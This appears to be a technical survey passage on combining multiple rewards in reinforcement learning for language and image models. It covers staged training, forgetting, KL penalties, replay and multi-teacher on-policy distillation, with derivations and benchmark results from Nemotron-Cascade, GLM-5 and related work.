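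A schedule can also introduce rewards gradually. *FlowAWR* follows a curriculum from DiffusionNFT, the image-training method described earlier. Training starts on ordinary prompts with three general rewards: PickScore, a second preference score, and a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt. It then moves to GenEval prompts and adds the GenEval reward, and finally moves to OCR prompts and replaces the GenEval reward with the OCR reward. The general rewards stay active throughout, so they can counter a loss of picture quality in the later stages, but the last stage has no reward for keeping what the model learned from GenEval.

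## Training on one reward after another

Sequential training gives each task its own stage, so every batch holds a single task and no other task's rewards can shrink its advantages. Developers can choose settings that suit the task, such as the learning rate and maximum output length, and train until the score on held-out prompts stops rising. They then test the model on every task, including earlier ones, before starting the next stage from that checkpoint.

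Training on one reward after another can also save time, because some outputs take much longer to score than others. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), running the tests on a batch of 1,024 programs took 416 seconds, even with parallel checking. Checking mathematics answers is orders of magnitude faster, so in a joint batch the mathematics answers would wait for the programs to be scored.

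### Why a later stage might erase an earlier one

A later stage has no reward for the earlier tasks, so performance on one of them can keep falling over hundreds of updates with nothing to correct it. Joint training partly corrects such declines. For example, when the model starts to fail on mathematics prompts, its groups of rollouts again contain both successes and failures, and training pushes it back towards success.

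Shen and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can lose an ability. In the milder case, the model succeeds less often on a prompt but still succeeds occasionally, so more training on that prompt can restore the ability. In the severe case, the model no longer produces any correct output, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. If the success rate has fallen to 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success. Retraining on a task may therefore fail to restore an ability that an intervening stage damaged.

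### RL's Razor

The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning changes a model too little to erase much. This fits the staged runs of Zhu and colleagues, in which all four tasks ended above their starting scores. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the argument most fully in *RL's Razor*. They claim that how much a model forgets depends on how far its outputs on the new task have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$, measured as
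$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big]$$
where $x$ is a prompt from the new task $\tau$ and $\pi$ is the trained model. They also claim that many policies can solve the new task, and that reinforcement learning tends to find the one closest to the starting model.

The proof of the second claim assumes a reward of 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the current policy's distribution over outputs for a prompt, and $S$ the set of correct outputs. Discarding the wrong outputs leaves the distribution $p(\cdot|S)$. For any distribution $q$ that produces only correct outputs,
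$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p(\cdot|S)) - \log p(S)$$
The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first term on the right is zero only when $q = p(\cdot|S)$. Discarding the wrong outputs is therefore the smallest change, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, that makes the policy always correct.

A policy-gradient step raises the log-probability of the correct outputs that the model sampled, which is the same as a gradient step towards fitting the model to $p(\cdot|S)$. Training thus alternates between discarding failures and fitting the model to the remaining outputs. If each fit is complete, this procedure converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent.

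Suppose the starting model $\pi_0$ gives a correct answer A to some prompt 20% of the time, a differently worded correct answer B 5% of the time, and a wrong answer 75% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers gives a policy $\pi$ that answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and its distance from the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is 1.39. Supervised training on worked solutions in the style of B would produce a model that always answers B, which is just as accurate but has a distance of 3.0.

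The theorem needs strong assumptions. The set of outputs must be finite, the model must be able to represent an always-correct policy, and its possible policies must form an exponential family, which those of a neural network generally do not. The errors left by incomplete fits must also add up to a finite total. Real training takes only one or a few gradient steps before sampling again. If the model in the example has a separate adjustable score for each answer and takes small steps, the more common correct answer gains probability faster than the other correct one. By the time 99% of the model's answers are correct, A has about 97% of the probability and the policy is at a distance of about 1.5. It is no longer the closest policy, but it is still much closer than the one that always answers B.

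The theorem minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, but the empirical law uses the reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which is infinite if the trained model never gives an answer that the starting model sometimes gave. The theorem also covers only the training prompts, so only experiments support the link between small changes on those prompts and intact abilities elsewhere.

### The experiments behind it

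Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used GRPO for the language models and a simpler policy-gradient method for the robot, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They also trained copies of the models by supervised fine-tuning on correct examples from other models. For the language models, they tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and older abilities, such as common-sense reasoning, instruction following and coding. As performance on the new task improved, scores on the older abilities barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

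To find out why, the researchers trained the language model on science questions with four objectives. These covered every combination of two choices: whether to use the model's own outputs or outputs from elsewhere, and whether to learn only from correct answers or from wrong ones too. Both objectives that used the model's own outputs preserved older abilities better, so the source of the data mattered more than learning from failures. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion across several tasks and model families, and finds that neither the advantage estimate nor a KL penalty explains most of the difference.

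They tested the law on a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The table shows how well several measures of change predicted this forgetting across about 500 runs per method, with 1 meaning perfect prediction.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model, on the new task | 0.96 |
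| The same, in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Weight change, scaled by each weight's importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Total weight change | 0.34 |

For the language models, the first measure gave a weaker but still substantial 0.71. In the digit task, the researchers also constructed labels that make every answer correct while changing the model as little as possible. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which supports the view that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model, not on the algorithm.

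These results show that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but that is weak evidence for a developer choosing between sequential and joint training. The experiments also cover only one new task at a time. Each stage of sequential training tends to stay near the model that the previous stage produced, but small changes over several stages can add up to a large one.

Robot models give some evidence on longer sequences. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in models that learned one task after another. Removing any of three ingredients made the models less stable: a large pretrained model, training on the model's own actions, and training an adapter instead of all the weights.

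### Nemotron-Cascade, stage by stage

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in five stages. The first stage used a reward model that predicts human preferences, and the second checked whether responses followed explicit instructions such as word limits. The last three covered mathematics, competitive programming and software repair, in that order. All stages used GRPO without a KL penalty. The table shows scores for the 8-billion-parameter version that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. The benchmarks are ArenaHard for the quality of chat replies, IFEval for instruction following, AIME 2025 for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming, and SWE-bench Verified for repairing real software.

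| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human preference | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Code | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

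The final model was 2.2 points below its best earlier score on ArenaHard, 1.9 on IFEval, 1.8 on AIME 2025 and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. The AIME drop could be chance even though the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, because the benchmark has only 30 questions. Later stages often improved earlier skills. The human-preference stage raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points, although its prompts contained no programming problems. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to shorter, less repetitive reasoning.

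The exception is IFEval, where the score fell by 20.7 points in the first stage. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between that stage's prompts and IFEval's, and to a reward model that favoured qualities that conflict with following strict instructions. The next stage trained instruction following directly and raised the score above its original level.

They give four reasons for expecting little forgetting:

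- The model generates its own training data, so it keeps producing old behaviours that still earn rewards.
- Rewards favour good outcomes and do not dictate exact words, so updates need not overwrite knowledge that remains useful.
- Severe forgetting requires rewards that conflict sharply, especially on similar prompts, and most of these rewards favour accurate, concise answers.
- They kept the prompts of different stages apart and moved from general skills to specialised ones.

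The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a code stage contains no chat prompts and so the model doesn't practise chat replies during it. The stage reinforces only habits that the two tasks share, such as careful reasoning. The third reason has the best support from the scores, since the one large drop came where rewards conflicted and prompts overlapped. The fourth also has some support, since the AIME 2025 score fell by 2 points in an early experiment when the researchers left mathematics prompts in the human-preference stage.

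The scores measure forgetting directly, but they do not show how a joint run on the same data would have done.

### What Nemotron-Cascade 2 changed

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the method in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* to a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. They changed the order and added a joint stage and a distillation stage.

| Stage | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
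|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human preference | Instruction following |
| 2 | Instruction following | Joint: science questions, tool use, structured output |
| 3 | Mathematics | Distillation from three teachers |
| 4 | Code | Human preference |
| 5 | Software repair | Long documents |
| 6 | | Code |
| 7 | | Software repair |

The developers moved instruction-following training to the front because it harmed chat quality, while the new human-preference stage barely affected instruction following. This order let them repair the damage later. The early stage also gave them a strong instruction-following teacher for the distillation.

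In the first Nemotron-Cascade, human-preference training had cut IFEval scores by up to 20.8 points. The contrast with the new stage could come from any of several changes that Yang and colleagues made at once. They used a much larger reward model that reasons about pairs of replies, added a small KL penalty, and trained for about 30 steps instead of about 800. Wang and colleagues had expected a stronger reward model to help, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

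The joint stage combined tasks with similar reply lengths and checking times. Yang and colleagues saw no losses on their benchmarks from mixing these tasks. But adding other domains to the long-document stage hurt unrelated benchmarks, so they trained on long-document tasks separately.

They also concede that a good order reduces forgetting without eliminating it. Some stages shortened the model's reasoning and made it worse at mathematics, and training on human preferences partly traded off against instruction following. The distillation stage was meant to restore what the model had lost, and used the model from before any reinforcement learning as the mathematics teacher.

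### The order of the stages

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training on instructions before human preferences gave much worse results than the reverse order. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, instructions came first. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on the model and its data. Five stages can be ordered in 120 ways, too many to test at this scale, so developers rely on experiments with pairs of stages.

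*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* reports the most controlled comparison, which trained Qwen-2.5-7B on chat and mathematics in both orders, with two passes through each dataset. Mathematics training after chat sharply lowered the chat score, while chat training after mathematics lowered the mathematics score less. The model trained on mathematics first also learned chat less well, finishing 9.6 points below a chat specialist, whereas the one trained on chat first finished only 1.3 points below the mathematics specialist.

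The researchers attribute the second effect to entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model with low entropy samples fewer alternatives, so training has fewer good replies to reinforce. Both orders gave similar trade-offs, though training on chat first was slightly better on average. Adding instruction following as a third stage lowered both earlier scores further.

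These losses are larger than those in Zhu and colleagues' staged runs, where a program could check the answers to every task. Chat rewards come from a model of human preference and may favour long, polished replies, which training on a mathematics reward need not preserve. That would also fit the fall in IFEval scores when Wang and colleagues trained on human preferences.

There is little evidence on how the order of rewards affects image models. *Flow-GRPO* trained a separate copy of the model for each reward, so its main results do not test order. The DiffusionNFT curriculum, described earlier, has no GenEval reward in its final OCR stage. The general prompt-matching reward stays active and may partly protect GenEval scores, but it probably does little to protect counting and positioning. Testing this would require GenEval scores from just before and after the OCR stage, and a second run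 with GenEval and OCR swapped.

### A penalty for leaving a reference model

The KL penalty in GRPO's objective, which prevented most of the loss of image quality in *Flow-GRPO*, can also protect earlier tasks. Yang and colleagues set its weight to 0.03 in their human-preference stage to preserve other abilities, and to zero in their instruction-following, joint and long-document stages. *GLM-5* (2026), which trained a large language model, removed the penalty from reasoning training to speed up learning.

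If the reference is always the original model, the penalty pulls against everything that earlier stages taught. If developers reset the reference at the start of each stage, as in the chat and mathematics experiments, the penalty protects the earlier gains but limits only the drift within one stage. In either case, training computes the penalty on the current stage's prompts, so it can keep a code model's answers to code prompts close to the reference while its chat replies change.

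### Replay of earlier tasks

The direct remedy for forgetting is to keep some earlier prompts in later stages. The model generates new answers to them, the original reward scores those answers, and if the scores fall, training pushes the model to recover. Later stages therefore train partly on several rewards at once. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on instruction following, human preference and tool use together in every stage, with safety added later. Between stages, the developers looked for the model's weakest behaviours and changed the data mixture to address them.

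Replay also helps within a stage. In their mathematics stage, Wang and colleagues dropped problems that the model always solved or never solved, since their advantages are zero. They put back 1% of the easy problems in case the model forgot them, and 10% of the hard ones in case it could now solve them.

Another form of replay stores the model's past correct answers. Shen and colleagues add the average log-probability per token of these answers, weighted by $\lambda$, to the GRPO objective. They draw a prompt at random and then one of its stored answers, so prompts with many correct answers do not dominate. Unlike replayed prompts, stored answers still provide a training signal when the model can no longer solve the problem. They are also close to what the model would produce, because an earlier version of it wrote them.

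They first tested replay of stored answers in supervised runs that followed the order of a reinforcement learning run. In all six combinations of model and domain, replay reduced the drop from the peak, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. It also increased the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, by 0.7 to 7.2 points. The success rate on a single attempt rose in three combinations and fell in three, by up to 2.6 points. In reinforcement learning, they report less forgetting and final success rates that match or exceed those of ordinary training. All of these runs used a fixed dataset, so they do not show how well replay protects one reward task from another.

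A developer can also build the earlier reward into the later one. In the instruction-following stage, a poor summary could earn the full reward by staying under its word limit. For the models that always reason at length, Wang and colleagues therefore set the reward to
$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \mathrm{sigmoid}(\hat R_i) & \text{if reply } i \text{ follows every instruction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$
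where $\hat R_i$ is the human-preference score after normalisation within the group. Replies that follow every instruction earn between 1 and 2, and those with higher preference scores earn more. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.6 points on ArenaHard during the stage and gained 37.8 on IFEval.

### Anchoring the weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises parameter changes, doesn't need prompts from earlier stages during the new one, but it must store a copy of the old parameters and an importance estimate for each.

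Shenfeld and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on limiting weight distance as a way to prevent forgetting. In the digit task, some models moved far without forgetting and others forgot after small moves, even when the researchers weighted each change by its importance to the old task. However, none of the runs they compared penalised weight changes, so the result doesn't measure how much protection a penalty would give. An adapter limits change more crudely, by keeping the original weights frozen.

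### Distilling from earlier checkpoints

Developers can also let some forgetting happen and repair it afterwards. *GLM-5* went through supervised training, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation in turn, and finally distillation, with the last checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. The developers drew prompts from each teacher's training set and mixed them in chosen proportions.

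The loss is GRPO's, but each token gets its own advantage:
$$\hat A_{i,t} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$
Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the student's output for prompt $x$. If the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. The advantage doesn't require comparing outputs, so one output per prompt is enough. GLM-5's earlier reasoning stage used groups of 32.

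This resembles the KL penalty, except that it uses the earlier tasks' prompts and a separate reference for each task. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage".

When Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics prompts only, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, back to the teacher's level, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25. On difficult chat prompts, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while human-preference training reached 80.7 in 160. The chat comparison leaves out the steps that trained the teacher. The mathematics teacher needed no extra training because it was a checkpoint the developers already had.

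Earlier checkpoints can also reduce forgetting during a sequence of distillation stages. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned logic, mathematics and code in turn. During the code stage, its score on GYM, one of the logic benchmarks, fell from 43.2 to 30.6, the largest drop in the first three stages. Its mathematics scores changed little after the mathematics stage. Training the student to match its previous version on replayed prompts gave a higher average score than the same sequence without this step.

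### Instruction following and safety after later training

Both Nemotron-Cascade models kept nearly all of their instruction-following ability through the later stages. The first model's IFEval score was 90.4 after the instruction stage and 90.2 after three more stages. On IFBench, a harder test, the second model scored 83.1 after its instruction stage and 82.9 at the end of training.

In one small test in *CFA*, GRPO on school mathematics problems also left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 98.3%. But the study found much more forgetting in models that take both images and text than in text-only models. A refusal rate so close to 100% can also hide smaller changes, such as weaker resistance to prompts written to get round the model's safeguards.

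Specialisation by other methods can do far more harm. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, turned Qwen3-4B into a role-play model by supervised fine-tuning, and its IFEval score fell from 83.2 to 67.7. Distillation from the original model raised the score to 79.7, and their improved version raised it to 80.4. A medical specialist based on Qwen3-8B had fallen further, from 84.7 to 49.0, and ordinary distillation left it at 48.1. The researchers used public prompts because they did not have the original model's training prompts, and the public ones may not have covered the skill that the medical model had lost.

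## Distilling specialist teachers into one student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation trains each specialist in a separate run, so the tasks can't affect each other while the specialists learn. This avoids the damage that later stages of sequential training can do. The specialists also do all the searching for high-scoring outputs, so the student only has to match their predictions, not find correct solutions itself.

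Distilling specialists into one student predates today's language models. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Andrei Rusu and colleagues trained separate networks on Atari games, then trained one network to reproduce their choices in all the games. The single network outperformed both the specialists and a network that had learned the games jointly by reinforcement learning. In *Distral* (2017), Yee Whye Teh and colleagues trained the task policies and a shared policy at the same time. The shared policy learned to match all the task policies, while a penalty kept each task policy close to the shared one. They wanted to stop the tasks' gradients from interfering with each other and one task's rewards from dominating.

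Rusu's student learned from games that the teachers played, whereas on-policy distillation uses the student's own outputs.

### The loss for a language model

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher for the prompt's task. The reverse KL between their distributions over replies $y$ to a prompt $x$ is
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_T(y|x)}\right]$$
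The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. Averaging over the student's distribution for the next token at each position gives
$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}\right]$$
where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. Ma and colleagues also divide the sum by the length of the reply, so that long replies are not weighted more heavily.

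Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens and that, at one position, the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 while the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The reverse KL loss at this position is
$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} = -0.168 + 0.122 + 0.139 \approx 0.092 \text{ nats}$$
The loss is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It rises steeply when the student uses a token that the teacher avoids, so training pushes the student hardest to drop such tokens. For example, if the teacher gave the tokens probabilities of 0.79, 0.2 and 0.01, the loss would be 0.49 nats, over five times as large.

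### The same loss as a policy gradient

The gradient of the loss at one position has the form of a policy gradient:
$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat A(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)\big], \qquad \hat A(v) = \log\pi_T(v) - \log\pi_\theta(v)$$
The GLM-5 developers used the advantage $\hat A$ in their final training stage. Computing it requires the teacher's probability only for the token that the student wrote. NVIDIA's *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD)*, the documentation of a training library, describes replacing the reward entirely with this advantage and applying it only to tokens that the model wrote, so text returned by a tool contributes nothing.

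The gradient estimate is noisy because it uses one random token at each position instead of the whole distribution. A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how one update would change these scores in the example, first with the exact gradient and then with each token the student might have drawn.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Exact push | First drawn (50%) | Second drawn (30%) | Third drawn (20%) |
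|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.34 | +0.21 | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.41 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.28 | +0.21 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | −0.12 | −0.07 | +0.08 | −0.55 |

The three possible updates average out to the exact one, but an update from a single draw can move a score in the wrong direction. If the student draws the third token, the update raises the second token's score, even though the student already uses that token too often.

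Training code can avoid this noise by summing over the vocabulary, but this requires sending the teacher's full distribution for every position. Ma and colleagues also tried using only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, which requires a corrected loss. For each token kept, the loss is
$$\pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - \pi_\theta(v) + \pi_T(v)$$
The last two terms place the minimum for each token where the student's probability equals the teacher's. Without them, the minimum would be at $1/e$, or 37%, of the teacher's probability, so training would reduce the probability of the tokens the teacher prefers. The 64-token form and the sampled form gave similar results with these teachers.

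### What a fixed trajectory leaves out

Ma and colleagues present the per-token formula as the gradient of the whole loss, but this holds only if the text before each token is treated as fixed. The student's choice of each token also affects which positions it reaches later and how well it matches the teacher there. The full gradient would therefore weight each token by the sum of the log-ratios from its position to the end of the reply.

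Suppose a student can open a proof in two ways, and the teacher gives each opening the same probability as the student does. The two models agree closely after the first opening but differ by 0.1 nats per token for the 50 tokens after the second. The full gradient would penalise the second opening by about 5 nats on average. The usual method gives both openings an advantage of zero and trains the student to match the teacher after either.

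Dropping this effect removes a lot of noise, because a token's advantage no longer includes whatever follows it. It also stops the student from lowering its loss by avoiding situations where it has most to learn. If the student can match the teacher everywhere, both versions have the same minimum. If it can't, for example because several teachers compete for its parameters, the two versions may reach different compromises.

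### The loss for an image generator

In the flow-matching sampler described earlier, each denoising step draws the next noisy picture from a Gaussian. Li and colleagues start the teacher's step from the student's noisy picture and use the same amount of noise, so the two Gaussians have the same variance $\bar\sigma^2$ in every coordinate and differ only in their means, $\mu_S$ for the student and $\mu_T$ for the teacher. The student's next picture is $x' = \mu_S + \bar\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and the log-ratio of the two densities is
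$$\log\frac{p_S(x')}{p_T(x')} = \frac{\|x'-\mu_T\|^2 - \|x'-\mu_S\|^2}{2\bar\sigma^2} = \frac{\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2}{2\bar\sigma^2} + \frac{(\mu_S-\mu_T)\cdot\epsilon}{\bar\sigma}$$
The last term averages to zero, which leaves
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T) = \frac{\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2}{2\bar\sigma^2}$$
In one dimension, means of 0.50 and 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a KL loss of 0.045.

Both means contain the same multiple of the current picture, which cancels. In *Flow-OPD*, Fang and colleagues write what remains in terms of the predicted velocities:
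$$\frac{|\Delta t|}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2\|v_S - v_T\|^2$$
Li and colleagues set the noise to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ is an overall noise level. The factor in front of the squared difference then becomes
$$\frac{|\Delta t|}{2}\left(\frac1a+\frac a2\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}$$
The noise level scales every step's loss equally, but the factor $(1-t)/t$ gives a step near the finished picture, at $t = 0.1$, 81 times the weight of an early one at $t = 0.9$.

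As $a$ approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, because Gaussians with different means stop overlapping as their spread shrinks to zero. For the noise-free sampler, which is their default, Li and colleagues therefore drop the variance and minimise $\tfrac12\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2$, which gives equal weight to steps of equal size. Students learned faster the less noise the sampler added, and the noise-free version was up to five times as efficient as one with $a = 0.7$. This may be because its intermediate images are cleaner and so closer to those in testing, which adds no noise. The equal weighting of steps could also have helped. The change of constant in the loss probably does not explain the gain, since optimisers such as Adam largely cancel it.

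### Why direct backpropagation is less noisy

The training code can differentiate the squared distance directly with respect to the student's prediction. The gradient with respect to the mean is $(\mu_S-\mu_T)/\bar\sigma^2$, with no random term. A policy gradient would multiply the sampled log-ratio by $\epsilon/\bar\sigma$. This gives the same gradient on average, but each sample's estimate points mostly in a random direction.

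The difference is large for pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium represents a 512 × 512 picture with 65,536 numbers, so with one sampled step, the policy-gradient estimate for the mean is typically about $\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or 256, times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of that length is noise. Averaging over many pictures and steps reduces the noise, but using the formula avoids it entirely.

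Fang and colleagues also train on the squared velocity difference, but one step in their justification is wrong. They equate the gradient of the KL with a policy gradient whose reward is the KL itself instead of the sampled log-ratio. At a given noisy picture, the KL is the same whichever next picture the sampler draws, so it only scales a term that averages to zero, and the policy gradient is zero on average, as Li and colleagues show. The mistake doesn't affect the training, because Fang and colleagues' loss doesn't depend on that step.

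Li and colleagues found that direct backpropagation learned faster and reached higher scores than a policy-gradient version. Their policy gradient is the exact gradient plus a noise term that averages to zero, so the test measures how much the added noise hurts. It does not cover the sampled form that language models use.

Direct backpropagation also treats the trajectory as fixed. The code generates the pictures first and doesn't differentiate through the earlier steps that led to each noisy picture, so the gradient doesn't account for how changing those steps could lead to pictures on which the student and teacher agree more closely.

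### One round of training

Each round of Li and colleagues' distillation has five steps.

1. Take the prompts for one task.
2. Generate pictures for them with the current student, keeping the noisy picture at every denoising step.
3. Run that task's teacher on each of these noisy pictures and compute the loss between its predicted mean and the student's.
4. Repeat for the other tasks and average the losses.
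5. Update the student once, then start again with the changed student.

For language models, Ma and colleagues mix tasks within each batch, with 35% mathematics, 35% instruction following and 30% software engineering. Each batch has 2,048 prompts with one reply each, whereas their joint reinforcement learning run used 256 prompts with eight replies each, so the same number of replies covers eight times as many prompts. They limit each advantage to between −5 and +5. The lower limit applies when the student's probability for a token is at least about 150 times the teacher's, and it stops a few such tokens from dominating the batch.

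The teacher reads a finished reply once and returns a probability for each token, which is much quicker than generating text. Ma and colleagues run every teacher as a separate service that scores finished replies while the student is still writing others, so the teachers added almost no time. In the reference set-up that NVIDIA describes, each distinct teacher gets its own machine, so ten teachers would need ten machines in addition to the student's. The set-up also includes a simple code check in which the student and the teacher are the same model, so the loss should stay near zero.

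Both systems send each prompt to exactly one teacher. Fang and colleagues add a second teacher, trained for image quality, and apply it to every prompt with weight $\lambda$. The weighted sum of the squared differences between the student's velocity and the two teachers' velocities is smallest when the student's velocity is
$$\frac{v_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,v_{\text{quality}}}{1+\lambda}.$$
For a prompt asking for a sign, the student's target is a blend of the text specialist and the image-quality specialist, which protects the look of the pictures but moves the target away from the best text rendering.

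Developers can repeat the procedure. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the distilled student, then distilled them back into the student, which improved further in both domains.

### Does distillation remove interference?

Sending each prompt to a single teacher prevents two task specialists from setting different targets for the same picture. Fang and colleagues say it also eliminates gradient interference between domains, but the tasks still share one set of parameters, so their gradients may still conflict.

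Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, measured the loss directly. They trained mathematics, code and instruction-following specialists from SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model. Three students that each learned from one specialist averaged 31.55 over six benchmarks. A single student that learned from all three scored 28.05, up from 25.67 at the start. The gap was largest in instruction following, where the shared student scored 43.6 and the separate one 49.8. The difference between separate and shared students is not quite interference as defined here, because the researchers kept each separate student's best result and did not match the amount of data.

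Most of the gap arises because tasks with long replies crowd out the task with short ones in the loss. Mathematics and code replies averaged about 10,500 tokens and instruction-following replies about 409, so instruction following had a fifth of the prompts but supplied only 1% of the tokens in the loss. When Gao and colleagues rebalanced the loss between tasks and kept the student's probabilities up to date within each batch, a single student reached 31.24, almost level with the three separate ones. Conflict between the tasks therefore explains little of the gap.

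They also checked whether the teachers disagree, by having all three score every token the student wrote. The highest and lowest log-probabilities differed by 0.126 nats on average, and by more than 1 nat for only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement from the loss lowered the scores by 0.5 to 0.75 points. The teachers therefore rarely disagree much about the same text. But gradients can still conflict, since a change that improves code replies can alter mathematics replies that no code teacher scores during training.

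Measurements of the gradients do show conflict. *EgoP²C* (2026) distils two teachers, one for planning and composing answers and one for perception, into a single model that reasons about first-person video. The paper compared the two losses' gradients on the same 32 pairs of samples at 12 checkpoints. All 384 cosines were negative, with a mean of −0.147, whereas unrelated gradients would give about as many positive cosines as negative ones. By the earlier calculation, though, at the mean cosine a summed update harms one task only if the other's gradient is at least about seven times as long.

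*UP-MOPD* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhu and Jin of *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*) distilled a medical specialist into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For mathematics prompts, the teacher was the starting model itself, to preserve its general abilities. One version of the training code discarded any update that would, to first order, raise either task's loss. All 645 discarded updates would have lowered the medical loss but moved the student away from the starting model on mathematics.

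The design makes such conflicts almost inevitable. The student begins exactly at the general teacher, where that teacher's loss is zero, so any medical learning that affects mathematics raises this loss, and its gradient then pushes the student back towards the teacher. The conflicts were mild, however. For the same 645 updates, the smallest correction that would avoid harm had a median size of 1.8% of the update's length and kept a median of 96% of the predicted medical gain.

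Conflicting gradients may or may not produce a harmful update, depending on how the optimiser rescales each parameter's step. Suppose two losses have gradients $(2, -1)$ and $(0, 3)$. A step against their average, $(-1, -1)$, lowers both losses. If the optimiser shrinks the first parameter's step tenfold, the step becomes $(-0.1, -1)$ and raises the first loss by 0.8. In the main UP-MOPD run, 1,391 steps included both domains. On 10% of them, checking the gradient and checking the optimiser's update gave different results about whether the step would be harmful. In most of these cases, the gradient check wrongly predicted harm. *UP-MOPD* therefore corrects the update after the optimiser step, which made each training step take about 1.4 times as long.

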